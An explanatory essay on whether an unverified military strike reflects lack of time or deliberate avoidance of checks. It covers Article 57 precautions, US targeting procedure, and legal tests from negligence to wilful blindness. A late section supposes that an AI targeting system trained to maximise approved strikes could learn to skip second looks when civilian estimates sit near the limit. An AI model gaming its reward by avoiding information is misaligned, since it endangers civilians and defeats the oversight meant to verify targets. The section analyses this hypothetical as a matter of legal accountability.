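# Did They Lack Time to Look, or Choose Not to? Reviewing Unverified Military Strikes

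## How a target is checked, and why a missing check is hard to interpret

Precautions in attack are the duties that the law of armed conflict places on an attacker to verify targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. They come mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They require only what is feasible, so a force can sometimes lawfully attack without a check. For example, a missile launcher may be minutes from driving into a tunnel, or a patrol may be taking fire from the building it wants to strike. Time-pressured non-verification means going without a check when making it would have let the target escape or endangered the attacker's own forces. Strategic avoidance means skipping a check that the force had the time and means to make, because the result might raise the forecast of civilian harm or block the strike. Self-created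 urgency falls between the two, since time was short, but only because of the attacker's own plan or tempo.

Military investigators, courts, UN commissions and journalists who review a strike often have to decide whether the attackers lacked time to check the target or chose not to. To do so, they need to know what an ordinary check involves and how much of it the law requires.

### The duties in Article 57

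The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reads this duty as wider than the rest of the article because "military operations" include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. The more specific duties concern attacks.

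Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. They are not required to guarantee that they are right. According to Quéguiner, a force does not have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. If doubt remains, it must obtain more information before attacking. A bombing raid on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction, which permits attacks only on military objectives. If time passes between the plan and the strike, the information needs updating. The force must also examine the target's surroundings to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack that fails this proportionality test is unlawful even against a genuine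 military target.

Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, for example by striking at a different hour, approaching from a different direction or using a more precise bomb. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians effectively unless circumstances do not permit it.

Finally, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already repeatedly attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia when planners began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in convoys that large. The planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. After reports that civilian vehicles were mixed in with military ones,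 they called off all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners may still be liable, since they should have had these doubts before the first wave.

Several states that often fight from the air, including the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran, have not joined the Protocol. They are still bound by customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states. The ICRC's study of customary law found, in *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), that the duties of constant care and of all feasible precautions apply both in wars between states and in civil wars. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) reaches the same view of Article 57's core, citing American and Israeli practice.

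The United States has disputed the word "feasible". It preferred "practicable" precautions and a test of reasonableness for command decisions, arguing that "feasible" would require too much of forces that are capable of more. The gap narrowed in July 2023, when the US Department of Defense added a section to its Law of War Manual on "feasible precautions" to verify targets and a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In the same update, the department also affirmed that commanders may act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have.

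### What counts as feasible

The usual definition of "feasible" comes from declarations states made when they joined the Protocol. The United Kingdom's declaration, reprinted in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), defines it as what is "practicable or practically possible" given everything known about the situation at that moment, on both the humanitarian and the military side. An earlier British version mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian considerations, which seemed to give military interests precedence. Nine other states made declarations similar to the later one.

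The British military manual, which Sassòli and Quintin quote, lists what a commander should weigh:

- the importance of the target and the urgency of the situation
- intelligence about what the target is for, and when the enemy will use it
- the nature of the target, for example whether it contains dangerous forces
- the weapons to hand, with their range, accuracy and radius of effect
- terrain, weather and light
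- how close civilians are, and whether an attack could release hazardous substances
- the risk that each option carries for the commander's own troops

A. P. V. Rogers, a British writer on the law of war, adds the time available for the decision and the staff available to process the information. The ICRC, in its online casebook, adds the availability of alternatives, and asks whether extra protection for the attacker's forces is in proportion to the extra risk for civilians. Practitioners with military experience, writing in the law and policy journal Just Security, point out that a check can be unfeasible because another mission needs the drone more.

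Several of these factors depend on the attacker's earlier choices, such as how many drones to send to the theatre, how many analysts to employ and how many targets to strike per day. Even if no sensor was free for a particular strike, those choices may have caused the shortage.

Force protection, meaning measures to keep the attacker's own or allied personnel safe, is the most contested item. In 1999 NATO kept its aircraft high to protect its pilots, and a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that flying lower would have improved the chance of avoiding the convoy attack. Rogers proposed a rule, which Sassòli and Quintin endorse, for crews who judge it too dangerous to get close enough to identify a target. They need not take that risk, but they should not attack if the lack of verification creates a real danger to civilians and holding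 off would not put the crew or friendly forces in immediate danger. An attacker who could not check the target is excused for not checking, but still needs grounds for believing that it was military.

### From nomination to release

The best-known procedure is the American one, much of which NATO shares. Outsiders know only its outline. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release the new version, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. The practitioners in Just Security caution that many of the procedure's steps grew out of counter-insurgency and would be unworkable against an enemy of comparable strength.

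Analysts first enter a planned target in a database, recording what and where it is, what it does for the enemy and which sources support that view. Other intelligence agencies may vet the entry. Staff then validate the target against the law and the rules of engagement (orders that restrict when and how troops may use force). They also compare it with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. These checks depend on accurate records. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because none of the databases used to verify targets held its correct location.

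Staff then request a satellite pass, a drone or an intercept. Requests regularly outnumber the sensors available, so it is ordinary for one to go unmet. Staff rank them by the commander's priorities, which rarely include civilian objects. The United States had placed specialists in its regional commands to gather information on civilian life for strike decisions, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme to a handful of people, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had asked to keep its full staff of 16 and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

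If a drone is available, its crew may watch the site for hours or days to establish a "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes, and when. During the attack, a second drone can scan the approaches for passers-by while the first guides the weapon. Cameras have a narrow field of view and do not show who is under a roof.

Positive identification means finding with "reasonable certainty" that the target is a lawful military objective. When nobody can see the target, the rules of engagement may require two forms of verification, such as a phone intercept and earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. The identification must also be maintained without interruption until the weapon strikes. If a drone crew loses sight of the person they are following, they must make a positive identification again.

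The collateral damage estimate is the attacker's forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. Analysts draw the radius within which a given weapon could do harm and look for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they try to reduce the risk by using a guided bomb, delaying the fuse so that the walls contain the blast, changing the direction of attack, or moving the aim point further away. If the concern remains, they estimate how many civilians the strike may kill or injure. According to Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, the system is designed to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, or below 1 percent for critical infrastructure.

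The estimate of civilian deaths helps determine who may approve the strike. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two deaths might move the decision from a targeting team up to a one-star general. A military lawyer advises and the commander decides. The crew who release the weapon still have a duty to stop if circumstances change. The British declaration limits that duty to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel the strike.

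### Fleeting targets and troops under fire

The full sequence applies to deliberate targeting, which means attacks planned in advance. Waldman and Paradis put the lead time at typically at least 24 hours and up to ten days. Dynamic targeting uses a shortened version of the same cycle for targets that forces find, or that become open to attack, during operations. Many of these are fleeting targets, which forces have only a short time to strike before the targets move or hide. A lawyer may not be able to take part in the individual decision, but lawyers must have advised on the approval system beforehand. Self-defence strikes, which respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, follow standing rules of engagement rather than the targeting manual.

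When time is short, the slower checks shrink first. Analysts cannot wait for a second kind of intelligence or request new collection, and vetting becomes a quick look or disappears. The research organisation RAND found that dynamic and self-defence strikes often lacked an intelligence package, a planned choice of weapon and a collateral damage estimate. A pilot, drone operator or air controller on the ground may instead make a "field" estimate during the fight. Positive identification can become easier when the enemy is shooting, but the shooting does not show who else is in the house with him.

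The law allows this compression up to a point. Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, as long as it leaves room for practical precautions. Quéguiner cites a study of the 2003 Iraq war in which Human Rights Watch judged that collateral damage assessments had usually worked fairly well for planned targets and poorly for emerging ones.

However, someone has to decide whether to call a strike self-defence. An Air Force officer told the *New York Times* that self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. Waldman and Paradis see this as a way around the safeguards, and they propose automatic audits of strikes that bypass the normal process. They accept that some emergencies are real. In 2018, at Deir al-Zour in Syria, about 40 American special operators called in aircraft against about 500 attackers. The Americans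 had identified the threat themselves, and despite the urgency, the orders appear to have gone through the ordinary channel, the regional air operations centre.

### How an estimate can fall when nobody looks

A collateral damage estimate covers the people and buildings that someone has entered into it. For a building recorded as civilian, the estimate uses a typical number of occupants for that kind of building, taken from population density tables. If anyone has observed how many people are there, that observation replaces the figure from the tables.

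Suppose a house stands beside an ammunition store. If the database lists it as a house, the table adds a few occupants to the estimate even though nobody has looked. If analysts mistook it for part of the military compound, the table adds no one. The estimate also leaves out a family sheltering in one of the store's outbuildings and people queuing for food in the street. An hour of drone footage might have brought many of these people into the estimate. Without it, the form shows a low number, and it would show the same number if the crew had looked and seen no one.

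Observation can also lower the estimate, for example when a night of watching shows that a house is empty. A planner who expects that result has good reason to request the drone. Planners may be tempted to leave it elsewhere when they suspect that observation would raise the estimate above the table figure, or past the point where a more senior officer must approve the strike. The error can also occur without bad intent, because analysts commonly fail to lower their confidence to account for evidence they do not have.

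### One trace, two explanations

Suppose a reviewer opens the file on a strike that killed a family. It contains a target nomination, an identification, a low estimate of civilian harm and an approval, but no footage of the house in the hour before the strike. The officer explains that the launcher was about to leave. An officer who was short of time would give that explanation, and so would one who preferred not to know. A sensor shortage or carelessness would leave the same gap in the file.

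The 2019 strike at Baghuz, in Syria, has been interpreted in very different ways. Allied Syrian fighters reported that they were under attack and that no civilians were nearby, and an American special operations commander had a jet drop three 500-pound bombs. Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar, watching live drone footage, saw a crowd of women and children. Estimates of civilian deaths range from four to 64. Waldman and Paradis treat the strike as one that circumvented the targeting process. A later review by a four-star Army general found that the commander had relied, through no fault of his own, on data that was not fully accurate.

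Lawyers judge an attack on what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand, so the number of dead cannot settle such a dispute. The outcome matters only as evidence of whether the attacker's earlier judgment was reasonable. An attacker may make every feasible check and still kill many civilians, or break the duty to verify and happen to kill none.

Much then depends on what information counts as available. The British declaration refers to information from all sources "reasonably available" to commanders at the relevant time. If that covers only what had already reached the commander, a force can reduce its responsibility by looking less, but not if it also covers what a feasible check would have found. Article 57 fits the wider reading, since a duty to verify would mean little if it required commanders to consider only the information they already had. Sassòli and Quintin argue that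 attackers who do not do everything feasible to verify have deliberately made themselves unable to tell civilian from military, and that a state can be responsible for negligence as well as for deliberate violations. An individual officer's criminal guilt is a separate matter, for which the reason for not looking is much more important, under tests such as recklessness and wilful blindness.

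## Legal tests for ignorance that could have been avoided

Lawyers can apply five tests to a failure to check a target. In rising order of blame, they are breach of the state's duty of precaution, negligence, recklessness, wilful blindness and intent. In one hypothetical case, an officer plans a strike on an ammunition store beside a house. The store cannot move, nobody is under fire, and a drone is free for an hour. The officer does not send the drone, and the bomb kills a family in the house. These facts are enough to decide whether the state breached its duty of precaution. The other four tests depend on what the officer knew, should have known or wanted.

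### The state's duty and the reasonable commander

A state breaches its duty of precaution when its forces skip a feasible check, whatever the officer was thinking. Here the check would have taken an hour and put no one at risk, so the breach is clear. According to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), the state must then end the unlawful conduct and make reparation through compensation, restitution where possible, and some acknowledgement of the wrong.

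Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer whose analysis Hathaway and Khan discuss, divides honest mistakes in military strikes into reasonable and unreasonable ones. An unreasonable mistake always violates the rules on precautions, because those rules set an objective standard, while a reasonable one does not. States often pay compensation for reasonable mistakes without admitting liability. Milanovic thinks the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was probably an unreasonable mistake. The crew sincerely believed they were bombing a Yugoslav procurement office, but plenty of feasible precautions would have prevented the error.

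The best-known test of reasonableness comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps shelled and sniped at Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), summarises the judgment. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of the "information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They judged one shelling disproportionate even though half the victims were soldiers, because of the civilian harm the attackers could expect when they planned it.

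The test protects an officer who made good use of the available information and turned out to be wrong. It gives less protection to one who chose to gather little, since a person who leaves an available drone on the ground is hardly well-informed. However, "information available" is open to the same dispute as the British declaration's "reasonably available". Blank, in *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), quotes Austria's declaration, which refers more narrowly to information "actually available" at the time of the decision. Blank also cites a 2010 German decision that was even more lenient towards commanders under particular pressure, recognising a violation only where the harm was obviously excessive and the commander had ignored proportionality altogether.

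The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), which reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign, goes further in paragraph 29. It states that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets, and must direct the forces to use their available technical means to identify targets properly. Under this paragraph, not having been told about the house does not excuse the officer. If headquarters had no routine for asking who lived next to a target, the failure began before the officer opened the file. The paragraph is a committee's advice to the tribunal's prosecutor, not a judgment, but lawyers often cite it because few other texts address how a force organises its knowledge.

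### Negligence

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, treats people as negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but were not. The officer in the example would be negligent if they never thought of the house but a reasonable officer would have. Hathaway and Khan observe that Milanovic's test for an unreasonable mistake is close to this one. The same facts therefore often determine both whether the state breached its duty to take precautions and whether a particular person was negligent.

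Negligence usually leads to discipline and rarely to a trial. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military took administrative action against 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them knew the building was a hospital. The Galić judges excluded "mere negligence" from the crime of attacking civilians, as did the NATO committee.

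Some lawyers would treat more unverified attacks as crimes. After separatists in Ukraine shot down a Malaysia Airlines passenger jet in 2014, William Burke-White argued that even an accidental attack would be a war crime if the attackers had skipped basic steps to verify the target. Kevin Jon Heller replied in effect that it was murder under domestic law but not a war crime, since the separatists seemed to have honestly believed that the plane was a military transport. A Dutch court later convicted three men of murder. Burke-White's view would make any serious breach of the duty to verify a crime, which the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments on attacks against civilians do not support.

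### Recklessness

People are reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. The officer would be reckless if they realized a family might be at home and struck without looking. UN investigators have described the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as reckless.

Time pressure affects recklessness in two ways. An officer with only seconds to decide may never form a clear view of the risk. An officer who does see the risk may still be justified in taking it, for example if soldiers would die during a delay. Neither applies to the ammunition store. Alex Whiting, writing about Kunduz, suggested that the typical reckless commander would have had time to reflect and been indifferent to whether the target was military or civilian.

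The 1999 bombing of a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Yugoslavia, shows how quickly a pilot's awareness can change. A NATO pilot released a guided bomb at the bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross it, and the bomb hit the train. The bridge was still standing, so the pilot fired a second bomb, which also hit the train, and ten people died. The NATO committee could not agree on whether the second shot involved recklessness, but it recommended no investigation.

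The Galić judges held that an attacker who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", the word Additional Protocol I uses for its gravest violations. The prosecution must show that the attacker was aware that the victims were civilians. If their status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in those circumstances could have believed they were combatants. This test helps a prosecutor when the attacker could see the victims. It is harder to use against an officer who saw only a coordinate, which gives little reason to believe that the people there were civilians or that they were combatants. A reviewer would then look for earlier signs that the officer was aware of civilians, such as a warning from an analyst or an old photograph with children in it.

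### Wilful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out the modern American test for wilful blindness in 2011, in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer found no infringement. Pentalpha said it had not known of SEB's American patent.

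The Supreme Court required that a defendant subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the Supreme Court thought was too close to recklessness. The Supreme Court still found enough evidence against Pentalpha, because the firm had chosen to copy an overseas model, which would not carry American patent markings, and had not told its lawyer about the copying.

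Both conditions are hard to meet in the case of a strike. An officer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the house is occupied may be reckless but does not meet the first condition. An officer who thinks it is probably occupied but never asks for the drone may not meet the second, because failing to ask is an omission, as are forgetting, delegating and leaving a form blank. The case is much stronger if the officer sends the drone away, tells its crew to keep the camera off the house, or asks an analyst not to put a concern in writing.

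Many cases of strategic avoidance would therefore fall short of wilful blindness. People in organisations can avoid information without doing anything conspicuous, especially when standard procedure does not require the check. Even if reviewers find no evidence that a drone was diverted or a message suppressed, the officer may still not have wanted to know.

If the two conditions are met, American courts treat the defendant as having known the fact. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. The ruling concerned patents and does not bind international courts. It is useful here mainly because it clearly distinguishes failing to look from acting to avoid seeing.

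### Intent

Intent to attack civilians means intending to make them the object of the attack, and failing to verify a target rarely proves that intent. The judges in Galić accepted that certain disproportionate attacks can support an inference that civilians were the real target, but that inference depends on the attack as a whole.

In strategic avoidance, the officer usually wants to destroy the store and would be glad to find the house empty, but avoids checking because the answer might stop the strike. The strike might have been lawful even if the officer had known about the family, since the law allows some incidental harm in an attack on a military target. So even with proof that the officer knew or was wilfully blind, the reviewer must still ask whether the harm would have been excessive once the family was counted. But if the house itself was attacked because it was mistaken for a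 military building, no military advantage could have justified making it the target.

### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

Courts disagree about how to treat recklessness, and their answer largely determines whether an officer who skipped a check can be a war criminal. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence by meaning to cause it or by being aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of a mere risk is not enough. The drafters considered including recklessness and left it out. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a pre-trial chamber interpreted the article to cover something close to recklessness, but the appeals judges rejected that interpretation in 2014.

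Under Article 30 of the ICC's statute, an honest belief that no civilians were present is a defence even if the belief was unreasonable. An officer who avoids looking can keep such a belief more easily than one who looks. A prosecutor could argue that wilful blindness amounts to knowledge, but Article 30 does not mention wilful blindness. The statute sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them, but this rule applies only if the subordinates committed a crime.

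Hathaway and Khan argue that Article 30 governs only the ICC. The court exists to try the gravest cases when states fail to, so it makes sense for it to require more than other courts do. Article 10 of the statute also preserves rules of international law that exist outside it. In their view, customary law treats recklessness as sufficient for war crimes such as wilful killing. They cite the ICRC, which has taken this position for decades, and a series of tribunal judgments. In one of these, Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that a person can be guilty if they order an act while aware of a substantial likelihood that it will lead to a crime. Hathaway and Khan acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent, since the same tribunal rejected recklessness for one form of murder.

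In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2020), Cox, a former US Army lawyer, accepts recklessness only in specific, limited conditions. Cox traces the authorities back to their sources. The ICRC's study of customary law supports its general rule with a single judgment, about the abuse of detainees in a prison camp. The Galić judges dealt with actual attacks but relied on an ICRC commentary, and later judgments repeated Galić. Cox calls this line of cases irreparably flawed and adds that tribunal decisions are only a subsidiary source of law, ranking below state practice. If recklessness were enough, many battlefield accidents would become crimes that any capable state could prosecute.

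Cox is right that the support is thinner than the number of citations suggests. The Galić case is also an awkward precedent for missing checks. The judges convicted Galić of terrorising civilians, which they held required proof that terror was his specific aim, and therefore dismissed the separate counts of attacking civilians. He commanded a long campaign of sniping and shelling, which is very different from failing to use a drone before a strike. However, the British military manual quotes the ICRC's definition of "wilfully" with approval, and the manual counts as state practice of the kind that Cox considers primary.

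Another objection, from Jens Ohlin, is that if intent includes recklessness, all lawful collateral damage becomes a crime, since the attacker knows that civilians will die and goes ahead. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate issue. The definition of recklessness supports them, because it covers only unjustifiable risks, and a proportionate attack on a verified military target is justified. Ohlin proposes that states create a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians. That would settle the dispute, but states would have to agree to expose their own officers to prosecution.

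For now, the outcome depends on the court. An officer who saw the risk to a family and struck anyway would probably escape conviction at the ICC, but might be convicted in a national court that accepts the wider reading of customary law.

### Urgency that the attacker created

Article 57 does not specify whether the feasibility of a check is judged when the strike is planned or when it is carried out. Suppose the officer had no hour to spare because headquarters had ordered 300 strikes by nightfall and had only enough analysts to check 60. The check was still feasible when headquarters chose that number, but no longer feasible by the time of the strike.

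A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, written in a personal capacity, argues that the duty to gather information begins before a commander faces an urgent decision. The legal text sets no time limit on either the duty of constant care or the duty to verify. Military manuals also include instructions to gather information that nobody could collect in a hurry. Australia's 2006 manual, for example, lists concentrations of civilians, civilians near military objectives and the nature of built-up areas. A commander whose patrol has just come under fire cannot find these things out in a few minutes, so the duty would mean little in such moments unless it applied beforehand. Where information is still lacking, the law may require the commander to slow down or hold fire.

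According to the post, feasibility also depends on rank. A junior officer cannot move drones between regions or hire analysts, but a senior commander can. The duty to obtain information can therefore extend up the chain of command, potentially to the top. Paragraph 29 of the NATO report supports this, since only senior commanders can set up an intelligence system. Article 57 also supports it, because it binds those who "plan or decide upon" an attack.

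The military case against examining why a commander lacked information is strongest when striking quickly prevents harm. A force that spreads 300 strikes over a week may give the enemy time to scatter its launchers and use them. A reader who commented on the post similarly argued that when emerging targets pose a real threat, a commander may have no time to collect and assess information on the scale the post recommends. People who join the fighting only temporarily also make it harder to plan ahead. Blank quotes practitioners who consider an alternative target unfeasible if attacking it would put the force at significantly greater risk. On this view, a lawyer who later reviews the decision should treat tempo and force protection as part of the circumstances the commander faced.

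Blank is mainly concerned with a war in which the enemy jams satellites, drones and communications. A force that loses its sensors this way did not cause the loss, but it must still verify its targets with whatever means remain. Blank recommends that forces train for such conditions and decide in advance what information about civilians to collect while they still can. A force that expected jamming but did not prepare in these ways would have a weaker excuse than one taken by surprise.

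The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A fast tempo is a legitimate military choice, and its benefits count when a reviewer asks what was feasible. Those benefits do not excuse a planner who foresaw that strikes would come faster than staff could check the targets and did nothing about it. That planner could have put the doubtful targets last, updated old entries on the target list before the campaign, or left out targets of little military value. When a driver falls asleep at the wheel, criminal lawyers similarly place the blame on the earlier decision to set out tired.

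On this approach, responsibility moves from the officer who released the weapon to whoever set the pace of strikes. The officer may have had no feasible check left, but still needed grounds for believing that the target was military. The planner decided weeks earlier, with time to think, and so cannot use a fleeting target as an excuse. But if the approach reached back to every budget and recruitment decision, any shortage would become a violation, which states have not accepted.

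Hathaway and Khan write that nothing in the law gives greater latitude for time-sensitive targets. This is true of the mental element, since a person who acts recklessly in haste is still reckless. But it would overstate the law on precautions, because the definition of "feasible" includes all the circumstances at the time, including urgency.

### Proposals to make ignorance costly

Criminal law deals badly with self-created urgency because it examines one person and one strike. A dozen officers may each make a small, defensible choice, and together those choices can leave the last officer no time to check the target. Hathaway argues that prosecuting more individuals would do little to correct a system that works this way.

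One proposal concerns proportionality. The US military killed 101 civilians when it attacked two snipers in al-Jadida, Iraq, without knowing that the building held explosives and sheltering families. It judged the strike proportionate because the people who approved it didn't know about the civilians. Hathaway writes that nobody would have approved it had they known. The present rule therefore gives an attacker little reason to find out, and each new strike is judged without regard to earlier ones.

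Hathaway suggests that states compare the harm and advantage they expected with what their strikes actually produced, and apply the ratio as a discount to later decisions. For example, if a force predicted 20 civilian deaths over a year and caused 60, while gaining the advantage it expected, its forecasts of deaths were too low by a factor of three. Commanders who would accept six deaths for a certain target could then approve a strike on it only if the forecast was two or fewer. A force that had overestimated harm could approve strikes with higher forecasts than before. Hathaway admits that reliable figures for actual deaths are hard to obtain. The scheme could also encourage forces to avoid investigating after their strikes, because a force that did not investigate would appear to have predicted the harm well.

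Other proposals are easier to adopt. The United States could require more people to review a target before approving it, except in immediate danger, and appoint a team to argue against proposed targets. It could hold planners responsible if their casualty estimates are consistently too low. It could also use its Law of War Manual, which never addresses intent directly, to explain what intent and recklessness mean. Hathaway would read states' duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions as a duty to find and correct repeated errors. This would make a state responsible for urgency it created itself, though states that already resist broad readings of the duty would probably resist this one too.

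### Whether better sensors raise the standard

All parties to a war have the same legal duties, whatever their equipment, and none has to own advanced sensors. Blank stresses that no rule requires them to use a particular technology. Under several military manuals, a commander doesn't have to use guided bombs and may save them for other targets.

In practice, however, a reviewer can expect more of a better-equipped force. A force with no drones cannot breach its duty by failing to use one, but if a force can keep a drone over a site for days, watching the site is feasible unless the drone is needed for something more important. Blank quotes the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who concludes that feasibility depends on the available technology and that the same duty may therefore require different things of the two sides.

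This could tempt a state to avoid obligations by staying ignorant on a larger scale, for example by cutting the staff who study civilian life near targets. The requirement to have an effective intelligence system still sets a minimum, even though the rule that no state has to buy sensors might seem to protect such a cut. Dismantling a working capability is also more clearly a deliberate choice than never having had one. A reviewer could fairly ask why the state made the cut and what consequences its commanders warned of.

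Blank warns that when governments advertise their precision, the public comes to treat every civilian death as proof of a violation. This can distort a review, because even a force with excellent sensors will sometimes check properly and still be wrong.

AI decision-support systems sort intelligence, propose targets or estimate harm for the people who decide. They affect the standard in two ways. If software can search a day of drone footage in a few minutes, an officer can no longer claim there was no time to review it. But software can also propose targets faster than people can check them, in which case the urgency is self-created.

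### Verifying the software as well as the target

Lawyers have generally discussed the duty to verify as it applies to the person who approves a target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, extends it to each earlier step. In these steps, people decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method and the features that mark someone as a member, classify individuals, and then identify and locate them. A mistake at any step can lead to an attack on a civilian. Wolf argues that because Article 57 exists to prevent such attacks, the duty must cover every step where a precaution could reduce the risk.

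Many of these systems rely on indirect signs. A uniform is a reliable sign that someone is a soldier, but members of armed groups often don't wear one. Software may instead combine weak signs, such as changing phones often or belonging to a certain chat group. Wolf cites Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza to rate residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. According to the magazine +972, the only check staff made on Lavender's proposals was whether the person was male. Israel disputes this account, and Wolf uses it only as an example.

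The first precaution Wolf proposes is to measure how often the software wrongly marks a civilian as a target. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the method is accurate enough to be lawful, or how much a further precaution would help. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose that a change to the software would halve its errors but delay its use. The delay is much easier to justify if 200 of every 1,000 people the software marks are civilians than if only ten are, because the change would spare 100 people from being wrongly marked instead of five.

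Commanders must also choose the confidence threshold at which the software proposes someone as a target. In another of Wolf's examples, a strict setting is right 99 times in 100 but misses half the real fighters. A looser setting finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. The human reviewer can catch some errors, but only with enough time and with information the software has not already used.

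This analysis lets states weigh military disadvantage at every step, so it sets no clear stopping point. But it does identify a form of avoidance that reviewers could easily overlook. A force that never measures its error rate can report that it knows of no problem, just as an officer who never sends the drone can report that nobody saw civilians. If the test would take a week and the force uses the system for a year, lack of time is a poor explanation for not running it.

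In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele similarly argues that commanders must examine the reliability of the software as well as the target, and that having a person make the final decision does not by itself satisfy the duty. Software can spread an outdated record through the whole process. People tend to trust its output too readily and may be unable to see how it reached a result. None of these problems is unique to AI, as Gbele accepts for outdated records, but speed and scale make them harder to notice.

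### Tests of the mind and systems that have been optimised

Recklessness and wilful blindness both depend on what someone believed, and software trained to maximise a score may have no belief that a court could examine. For example, developers might train a system that plans drone flights and strikes by rewarding it for each approved strike and penalising it for delay. A second look at a target sometimes reveals civilians, which stops the strike and lowers the score. Training could therefore produce a system that seldom requests a second look when the civilian estimate is just below the limit. This would resemble strategic avoidance, although nobody had chosen it and the system might have nothing equivalent to a suspicion about the target.

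The Global-Tech conditions are hard to apply to such a system. A number inside the software that represents a high chance of civilians might count as the belief that the first condition requires. But training can shape behaviour without creating such a number, and even if one exists, it is not obviously a belief. The second condition requires deliberate action, but the system's tendency not to look came from many small adjustments during training, none of which was a decision to avoid a particular fact.

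The people around the system may also not meet the tests. The developer did not know about the house, the officer saw only a low estimate and a recommendation, and the commander who bought the system knew that it was fast. Each may lack the awareness that recklessness requires, even if the system as a whole avoids information more consistently than any officer would. Hathaway and Khan leave open whether someone who sets up such a system, without meaning to kill civilians unnecessarily, has a legal duty to fix it.

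The duty of precaution and the test of negligence are easier to apply because neither requires proof of what anyone believed. A reviewer can ask whether the state tested how often the system requests another look, whether it compared that rate just below and well below the approval limit, and whether a competent commander would have done so. Under the stricter tests, a commander who read that the system rarely requests another look near the limit, and used it unchanged without good reason, was reckless. One who expected that result and cancelled the test to avoid seeing it was wilfully blind, much as Pentalpha was.

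## Calculating when another look was worth the delay

To judge whether a check was feasible or a risk was justified, a reviewer has to compare the drawbacks of checking with the harm it might have prevented. Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, makes that comparison explicit.

### The value of a look

The value of information is the expected result of deciding after a look, minus the expected result of deciding now. An expected result is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 article in which Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, applied the idea to a company bidding for a contract. The company is unsure of its own costs and of its rivals' lowest bid. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either figure, and calculated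 how much the company's expected profit would rise. Learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs, although the range of uncertainty about the bid was only twice as wide. If the company knew that bid, it could control whether it won the contract.

The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what any real inquiry is worth, because a real inquiry can be wrong. Information has no value unless it could change the decision. An officer may be very unsure what model of launcher is in a yard, but finding out is worth nothing if the officer would strike any model.

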